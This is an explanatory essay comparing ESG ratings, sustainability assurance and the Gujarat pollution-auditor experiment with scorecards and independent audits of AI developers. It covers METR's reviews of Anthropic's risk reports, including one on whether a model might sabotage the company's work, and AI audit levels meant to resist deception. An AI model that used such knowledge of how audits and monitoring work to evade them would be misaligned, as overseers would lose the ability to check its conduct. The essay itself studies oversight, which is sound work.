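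When the researchers used CDP's grades as the disclosure score, membership of a leading stock index such as the FTSE 100 was the strongest predictor of greenwashing. That effect disappeared when they replaced the grades with an environmental score from LSEG, which now owns Asset4's ratings, and kept the companies and emissions data the same. Heavy users of renewable energy had smaller gaps under both scores, so some findings do hold when the rater changes.

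The two versions of the gap correlated at only 0.54, even though both contained the same emissions figures. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a correlation that low would put roughly a third of the companies above average for greenwashing on one measure and below average on the other. The study doesn't report the actual share.

### The case for letting raters differ

Some of the same researchers argue against forcing raters to agree. In a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) points out that ESG has no single measurable outcome like default in credit ratings, and argues that investors should pick the rater whose method fits their priorities. A pension fund worried about climate lawsuits and a church that objects to child labor want different things from a score. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) add that a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that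 companies could learn to manipulate. They also think the existing scores contain some real information despite the noise.

This defense works well for differences in scope and weights, which reflect what people value, but less well for differences in measurement. Two investors who care equally about labor practices still get different answers from different raters, and neither can tell which answer is closer to the truth. Even if the raters agreed, they could all be relying on the same false report. One leading ranking named Volkswagen the most sustainable carmaker days before its emissions cheating became public.

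The European Union has mostly accepted the argument for letting ratings differ. Its regulation on ESG raters, adopted in 2024 and applicable from July 2026, requires them to obtain authorization from the EU's securities regulator, publish their methods and manage conflicts of interest, including by keeping ratings separate from consulting, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Publishing the methods makes it easier for investors to see why two ratings differ, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to test a rating against what the company actually did.

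### Three scorecards for AI developers

Several groups now rate AI developers too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gives them letter grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores their safety frameworks. A Stanford-led team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what developers disclose about how they build their models and how people use them.

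| Scorecard | What it scores | Evidence | Weights | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Public documents, outside safety tests, news reports, a survey of the companies | Left to each reviewer within a domain; the six domains count equally | Anthropic C+ to Mistral F |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Twelve safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | The text of the frameworks | Fixed in advance | Anthropic 34% to Cohere 8% |
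| Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosures by 13 companies, on 100 indicators | Public information and companies' own submissions | One point per indicator | IBM 95 to xAI and Midjourney 14 |

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Small differences in judgment can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because it averaged 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

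SaferAI's scorers looked for specific commitments like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18%. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score only 54%.

The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. So although the two scorecards appear to agree better than ESG ratings do, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks give the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta change places.

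IBM, which the institute doesn't grade, leads the Transparency Index by a wide margin, and the big frontier developers are in the middle. The two lists differ mostly in scope, since a company can be very open about its training data without building anything dangerous enough to need a safety framework. xAI does poorly on both.

The institute's grades may also show a rater effect. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment. Anthropic may be the most careful company in those five, or reviewers who think well of it may grade it higher in every domain. Outsiders can't tell which, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

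### Documents or conduct

SaferAI and the Transparency Index score what companies write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Semafor nonetheless reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that a score of 100% on SaferAI's scale meant a company had "implemented" its measures in an exemplary way, which nobody can learn from a policy document. SaferAI's scores are still useful for judging whether a promise is precise enough to check. Many promises aren't, because phrases such as "may consider" don't commit a company to anything.

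The AI Safety Index is meant to go further. Its Current Harms domain uses outside tests of the models, along with the record of incidents and the companies' military work, and this changes how the companies rank. Meta is fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a safety framework, but on Current Harms it gets a D- and they each get a C-. The domain makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, and the other five domains depend much more on what companies publish or tell the institute.

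The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Its July 2026 report, based on evidence collected through June 3, listed Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts at safety. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had long failed to cover its contractors. Nobody grading the company from its published reports could have known this.

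Testing models directly avoids part of this problem because the results don't depend on a company's description of its model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a scorecard that rates how models behave as autonomous agents. Scores varied widely, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. Such testing can't show whether a company protects its model weights or monitors its contractors, so the other scorecards are still needed.

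### Whether bad grades change anything

Ratings have sometimes improved conduct in older industries. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) found that American companies that received poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. Most of the improvement came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could cut emissions cheaply. Poor ratings seem to work best on companies that already have other reasons to improve.

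AI developers have responded most clearly by disclosing more. Average scores on the Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between its first two editions, largely because developers gave the researchers previously unpublished information. The average then fell to about 40 in the third edition, partly because of new, harder indicators. The institute also obtained more answers to its survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. In 2026, five of nine companies responded, but xAI, which had responded before, did not.

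Meta is the best candidate for a developer that improved after a poor grade. It rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index after it published a fuller framework and ran more tests. But it also had new leadership and faced approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, and no evidence separates the effect of the grade from the effects of these other pressures. xAI fell from a D to an F, with no sign that it had responded to the earlier D.

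The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The press had not noticed the vanished climate targets, but it noticed this, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest in that domain. When a grade averages 37 indicators, a company can drop even a central promise and keep its grade, and it can weaken its commitments somewhat and still rank first if its competitors are weaker.

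## Assurance statements on sustainability reports

Rating agencies, like the groups that grade AI developers, mostly take companies' published figures as true. To make those figures more believable, many companies pay an outside firm, called an assurance provider, to check parts of their sustainability report and sign a conclusion. More than half of companies worldwide now buy this service, according to an estimate that Donna Carmichael, Kazbi Soonawalla and Judith Stroehle cite in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, KPMG and Ernst & Young) have over 60% of the global market, and specialist environmental consultancies have much of the rest. Companies usually choose and pay their own providers.

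### How an assurance engagement works

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its 40 factories emitted 1.2 million tons of carbon dioxide last year. The company and its assurance provider first agree that the provider will check that figure, and on the criteria for judging it. For emissions, the usual criteria come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for deciding which sites count as the company's own and how to calculate emissions from fuel use. Each cubic meter of natural gas burned produces roughly 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned 10 million cubic meters would report about 19,000 tons.

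The provider then sets materiality, the size of error that would matter to someone using the report. Providers often choose 5% of total emissions, which is 60,000 tons in this case. If the company left out a factory that emitted 50,000 tons, the omission alone would not change the conclusion. But providers add up the errors they find, and a second omission of 15,000 tons would take the total past the limit. The company would then have to correct its figure or accept that the provider will describe the problem in its conclusion. Even a 1% error can be material if it makes a missed target look met.

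Next the provider gathers evidence by interviewing staff, reading fuel bills and repeating calculations, and then it writes its conclusion. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the company's own records, and the provider rarely measures emissions itself. Even careful assurance is therefore weaker than a back-check, in which someone independently measures the same thing again.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

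Companies can buy two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work the provider does and how it words the result.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Ask staff how they compiled the figure, compare it with last year's and with factory output, follow up on anything odd | Also test the company's internal controls, visit a sample of factories, trace figures back to bills and meters |
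| Typical wording | "Nothing has come to our attention" that suggests a material error | "In our opinion", the figure meets the criteria in all material respects |
| Cost | Much lower | Closer to that of a financial audit |

Suppose staff at several factories have used the wrong conversion rate for gas for years. A provider giving limited assurance compares this year's total with last year's, sees nothing odd because both contain the same mistake, and truthfully reports that nothing came to its attention. A provider giving reasonable assurance would probably find the mistake when it recalculated emissions from the gas bills, but either provider might miss a faulty gas meter.

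Most financial audits of listed companies give reasonable assurance, while most assurance statements on sustainability reports give only limited assurance. Readers who don't know how thoroughly the provider checked can easily misread a limited conclusion's "we found nothing wrong" as "nothing is wrong."

### The standards that providers follow

ISAE 3000 is the general international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which also writes international standards for financial audits, issued the current version in 2013. It covers how a provider plans its work, gathers evidence and reports, but the criteria for judging the company's report come from whoever wrote the reporting rules. Assurance on sustainability reports is nearly always what the standard calls an attestation engagement, in which the company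 measures something and the provider checks the result. In the other type, a direct engagement, the provider does the measuring.

AA1000AS comes from AccountAbility, a consulting and standards organization, and starts from the company's dealings with the people it affects. In a "Type 1" engagement, the provider judges whether the company follows four principles, which are to include those people in its decisions, identify the issues that matter, respond to them, and measure its impact. A company can have an AA1000AS statement of this type without anyone having checked its numbers. A "Type 2" engagement adds a check on selected performance figures. The two levels of assurance are "moderate" and "high".

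The auditing board published ISSA 5000, its first standard for sustainability reports in general, in November 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, though providers may use it earlier. For companies that report by calendar year, the first statements under the standard will cover 2027 and appear in 2028. ISSA 5000 covers both levels of assurance and gives more guidance on estimates, forecasts and information from suppliers. Consultants as well as accountants can use it if they meet equivalent rules on ethics and quality control.

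All three standards leave the choice of assurance level to the company or to the law. The EU planned to move companies from limited to reasonable assurance but has dropped the plan. Under voluntary assurance, the company also chooses which figures the provider checks. ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 say a provider should refuse an engagement without a "rational purpose", for instance if the company has left out the important figures for no good reason, but the provider judges whether the purpose is rational.

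### Four checked figures in eleven pages

Experian, a consumer credit company, hired PwC to give limited assurance on its 2021 *Sustainable Business Report*. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, PwC verified only four figures, which were marked with a superscript "A" that the report explained in very small print. Most readers would assume that PwC had checked all the figures, because its letter came after eleven pages of them, covering the board, employees, social measures, carbon emissions and energy use.

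The letter supports the modest conclusion that PwC did a limited amount of work on those four figures and found no sign of a material error in them. It does not cover the other figures. If Experian had based a headline claim on an unmarked figure, a reader would have found PwC's signature a few pages away but no evidence that anyone had checked the claim.

Taylor Wimpey, a British homebuilder, reported nearly 100 sustainability measures in 2020. The Carbon Trust, a consultancy, assured three of them: direct emissions, emissions from purchased energy, and energy use. These three measures exclude most of the emissions linked to a new house, which come from making its cement, bricks and steel and from heating it afterward. Even if the assurance was sound, a buyer could learn little from it about the climate effect of Taylor Wimpey's houses.

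### Following up on FTSE 100 companies

Carmichael, Soonawalla and Stroehle found these two cases while studying the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market. They collected the assurance statements of the 73 companies that had obtained one in 2020 or 2021. The statements were hard to find because companies put them in 16 places and used ten names for a sustainability report. Few were longer than two pages, and only a handful of companies had paid for reasonable assurance on any of their figures.

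The researchers sorted the problems into misleading statements, obfuscation and diversion. The clearest misleading statement came from the private equity company 3i, which claimed reasonable assurance of its 2020 emissions although the letter from its provider, Carbon Intelligence, gave only limited assurance. 3i repeated the claim in 2021 and corrected it in 2022. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a copying mistake or an attempt to claim undeserved credit.

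United Utilities, a water company, said it had obtained assurance on its climate disclosures. When the researchers asked what that meant, a spokesperson said the assurance was "of effective disclosure rather than assurance of data". A different provider had checked the company's emissions figures. United Utilities maintained that its reporting made the distinction clear.

The researchers' examples of obfuscation included Experian, Taylor Wimpey and Admiral, an insurer whose assurance letter they obtained only by messaging its social media team. The letter referred readers to a separate "footprint document", which Admiral refused to share because it contained internal data. Avast, a security software company, kept its whole letter confidential.

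Diversion meant leaving out information a reader would need, or not answering questions about it. Severn Trent, another water company, published its provider's letter, but the letter didn't identify the figures checked, the criteria or the level of assurance. The company never answered the researchers' emails.

Some companies did much better. Mondi, a packaging manufacturer, bought reasonable assurance for its energy use and its direct and purchased-energy emissions, and limited assurance for most of its other main figures. Its provider set out the scope and criteria clearly. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article acknowledges that a company may measure carefully but explain itself badly. The study is good evidence that readers often couldn't tell what a provider had checked, but the researchers did not remeasure anything, so they could not say how many reported figures were false.

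### Better-looking reports and truer ones

In *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures* (2012), Moroney, Windsor and Aw compared large Australian companies that bought assurance with those that didn't, and found that the companies with assurance scored higher on an index of disclosure quality. Companies score higher on the index when they disclose more and are more specific, which is useful to readers, but a false figure can score as well as a true one if it is equally detailed.

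Corrections come closer to measuring accuracy. Ballou and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate figures from earlier reports. This is probably because assurance providers find mistakes, which would be a point in favor of assurance. But companies willing to pay for assurance may employ more careful staff, who would have found the mistakes anyway. A restatement may also reflect a change of method, and it doesn't prove that the new figure is right.

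Neither study checked the reports against independent measurements of emissions at companies with and without assurance, which a firmer answer would require. There is therefore stronger evidence that assurance makes reports look better than that it makes them more accurate.

Accountants can reasonably answer much of this criticism. Limited assurance costs less than a full audit, and they have never sold it as one. Companies have kept financial ledgers for centuries but have collected emissions data for only a few decades, so many could not yet pass a stricter check. A provider can also check three figures well when its client asks for only three. ISSA 5000 should make assurance statements more uniform.

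This reply is a better defense of the providers than of the companies' use of their letters. A label helps only readers who know what it means, and KPMG advertises that its services "help to instill confidence" in management's decisions. The three Oxford researchers still consider outside assurance essential. They want each company to disclose the method it used, exactly which figures the provider checked, the level of assurance, and any document readers need to understand the letter.

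### Four levels for AI audits

AI developers have no equivalent of ISSA 5000. The nearest thing is the scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Level | Access and scope | Resistance to deception | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides; mainly about particular systems | Low; the auditor takes much on trust | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
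| AAL-2 | More non-public information; covers the company's risks as a whole | Better; the auditor depends less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider and deeper, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Higher, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test even the assumptions that other audits accept | The auditor can rule out deception that would change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

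Resistance to deception matters more in verifying AI developers' safety claims than in most sustainability assurance. Providers of limited assurance generally look for mistakes and have little chance of catching a company that carefully falsifies its records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to reach conclusions they can trust even if the developer is trying to deceive them. For this, auditors could be given access to the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company allocates its computing power, and could interview staff.

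Audit conclusions about AI also need to stay accurate for longer. Last year's emissions are fixed, but a developer may change its model or safeguards the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic deep assessments with new reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. Auditors would withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it had changed. Continuous monitoring might have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers much sooner.

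### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done the most to show what such an audit might look like. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims, with very different amounts of access. In March, Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) judged whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

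Two months later, METR reviewed the part of the February risk report about AI models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the research alone.

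METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Many assurance statements would have reported only the favorable conclusion. The review had a gap, since METR relied on some non-public evidence and, as it acknowledged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not consider whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

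Other reviews were closer to limited assurance. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) worked mainly from 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. METR could also test the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary, subject to METR's approval. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the section of the August report on misaligned models, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

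In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive the "employee-like access" that Amodei had called for in September. Anthropic argued that it can't publish all its evidence, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors work under much the same arrangement.

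### What the August report left out

METR published two documents on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report, this time with the private version and a large amount of internal data. METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

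Much of the problem was one phrase in the public version, where Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

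A checker concerned only with literal truth would have passed the sentence, since 1.97 is less than two. A checker concerned with materiality would not have, because a reader who hears "not yet by a factor of 2" may picture 1.3 or 1.5 and worry less. METR could see the difference because it had both versions, while outsiders could not. The Oxford researchers caught 3i in much the same way, by reading its report next to its provider's letter.

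### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was closer to what accountants call a direct engagement, because METR made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving instead of judging a figure Anthropic had published. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

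The material was unusually rich. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of it, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The unreleased models mattered to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models rule this out.

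METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or another model can grade. The main public evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

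The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Members of the team disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

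Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

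Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's table gives readers far more information than Admiral gave them about its footprint document, but METR's conclusion still depends on evidence they can't see. Brundage and colleagues would publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

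### How much assurance this gives

METR's access in the autumn went well beyond AAL-1. METR saw private data, interviewed staff and could compare a public claim with internal records, all of which fit AAL-2. But its scope was too narrow for that level, because it studied one question and did not assess the company's risks as a whole. It did not test the unreleased models, and had not asked to. Nearly all its data came from Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests. METR's access is best described as AAL-2 for a single subject. A company determined to mislead METR could probably still have done so, though nothing suggests that Anthropic tried.

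The accountants' levels of assurance fit less well. METR gave a positive estimate, as a provider of reasonable assurance would, but with a margin of error that no provider would accept for emissions. A company with the same proportional margin would report 1.2 million tons and say that the true figure could plausibly be as low as 780,000 or as high as 1.8 million. METR could not have removed most of this uncertainty by being more careful. AI research has no equivalent of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so METR had to choose the index, the starting date and the models to include, and different choices gave different answers.

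Before these reports appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

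METR published its finding that the August report understated the acceleration, which is evidence against the idea that these ties decide its conclusions. The concern about its authority is harder to answer. METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for fees, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question and had no power to insist on an answer.

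## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

METR depends on Anthropic for access, and most assurance providers depend on their clients for fees, so both have a reason to go easy on the companies they check. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters by changing who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They found that false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and that the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

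### Audits that cost less than honest work

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court concluded that government inspections were not controlling pollution. It ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons and took samples of wastewater and chimney gas. Its report went to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

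The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports for other plants.

An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples at those prices. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry groups sued to end the audits because the board never followed up on them, but they lost.

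Limiting an auditor to three years at one plant did little to prevent lenient audits, because the next client also wanted a favorable report. An auditor known for leniency could keep finding new clients.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants, most of them textile factories, that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

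Under the new system, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of being paid by the plant. The fee was enough to cover honest work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges audited a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

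In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely readings vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −1. They averaged each auditor's scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

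Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants and took readings there. The researchers did not pass these readings to the board or use them to set anyone's pay. The visits let the researchers compare auditors' reports with someone else's measurements under both systems.

### What the back-checks found

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

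Readings can cluster just below a limit without fraud. Plants might aim for the limit to save money, or a friendly government might have set it where most plants already were. But either explanation would have produced the same cluster in the back-checks, and they showed none. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. It was apparently cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to document a very low one, so false reports also denied clean plants credit they deserved.

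| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average underreporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still placed far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks did.

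Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues used these firms to check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms, and found that it had not. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired them itself. When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, the result pointed the same way but was less certain because they had fewer readings.

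This is good evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters. The researchers cite an older argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat result suggests that the incentives behind such bias can change quickly, although random assignment also reduced that involvement.

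There is similar evidence from New York State, where drivers choose who inspects their cars' emissions. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that inspection stations with more local competitors passed more cars. The study was not an experiment, but one would expect this pattern when customers can choose a station that is more likely to pass them.

### Pollution fell where penalties were likely

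About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. For organic waste in water that plants discharged without further treatment, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter, so even a fifth of that exceeded the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

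The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and many of them remained over the limits. The board's penalties explain this well, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% of the time for readings above ten times the limit.

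A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the measured difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were also high.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, describes a second experiment. Retired staff of the pollution board made extra visits to some plants, which raised inspections from about two a year to four. The board cited these plants for more violations, but in the early results their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between a visit and a penalty. Adding inspections therefore seems to have achieved less than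 making the existing audits honest.

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

The experiment offers weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began. The control group had no similar jump, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful. During the surprise visits to control plants, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their clients, which suggests that the fear of a second measurement matters by itself. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so something else that changed at the same time could explain it.

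The results also cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might shrink later, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but call these numbers far from definitive. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment of auditors for the whole state, though that doesn't guarantee that the early gains will last. In the experiment, the researchers ran the lottery and raised the money themselves, so it did not test whether a government would do both honestly year after year.

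### The auditor's calculation

An auditor who cares only about money tells the truth when

p × L > R + S

Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor then loses. R is the repeat business the auditor keeps by filing the false report, and S is what the auditor saves by not taking measurements.

This example uses some figures from Gujarat. A plant paid its auditor 24,000 rupees, and real measurements would have added about 26,000 to the auditor's costs, so S is 26,000. Suppose a made-up report costs 10,000 to produce, which leaves a profit of 14,000. An auditor in its first year with a plant can hope for two more years of that profit, so R is 28,000. If the board decertifies the auditor, a team with 15 plants loses two years of profit from each, or 420,000 rupees in total. Suppose the board decertifies one in three of the auditors it catches, so L is 140,000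 on average. Suppose also that back-checks raise the share of false reports that are discovered from 1% to 20%.

| Arrangement | Gain from lying (R + S) | Expected loss (p × L) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant picks the auditor, no back-checks | 54,000 | 1,400 | Lying |
| Random assignment alone | 26,000 | 1,400 | Lying |
| Back-checks alone | 54,000 | 28,000 | Lying |
| Random assignment and back-checks | 26,000 | 28,000 | Honesty, narrowly |
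| Both, plus accuracy pay | 26,000 | 63,000 | Honesty |

In the last row, an exposed auditor also drops from the best-paid half to the worst-paid quarter and loses 17,500 rupees on each of ten audits. Changing my assumed values would change the figures, but random assignment would still lower the gain from lying and back-checks would still raise the expected loss. Either one alone may not be enough to deter lying. A fair fee also matters, because an honest auditor paid 24,000 rupees for work that costs 40,000 will soon leave the business.

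The same calculation applies to AI. If an audit firm earns $5 million a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, R is $20 million. If a false conclusion has a 2% chance of coming to light, the firm must stand to lose more than $1 billion for honesty to be more profitable. At a 20% chance, that threshold falls to $100 million. Few audit firms have a billion dollars to lose, so a regulator would probably gain more from extra back-checks than from heavier penalties.

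### What today's AI evaluators depend on

For METR, which takes no fees from Anthropic, R is future access. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, but they too have mostly tested unreleased models with the developers' consent.

Funding has also caused disputes. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced a strong score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch kept back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, and nothing showed that OpenAI had cheated, but outsiders had judged the score without knowing about the funding.

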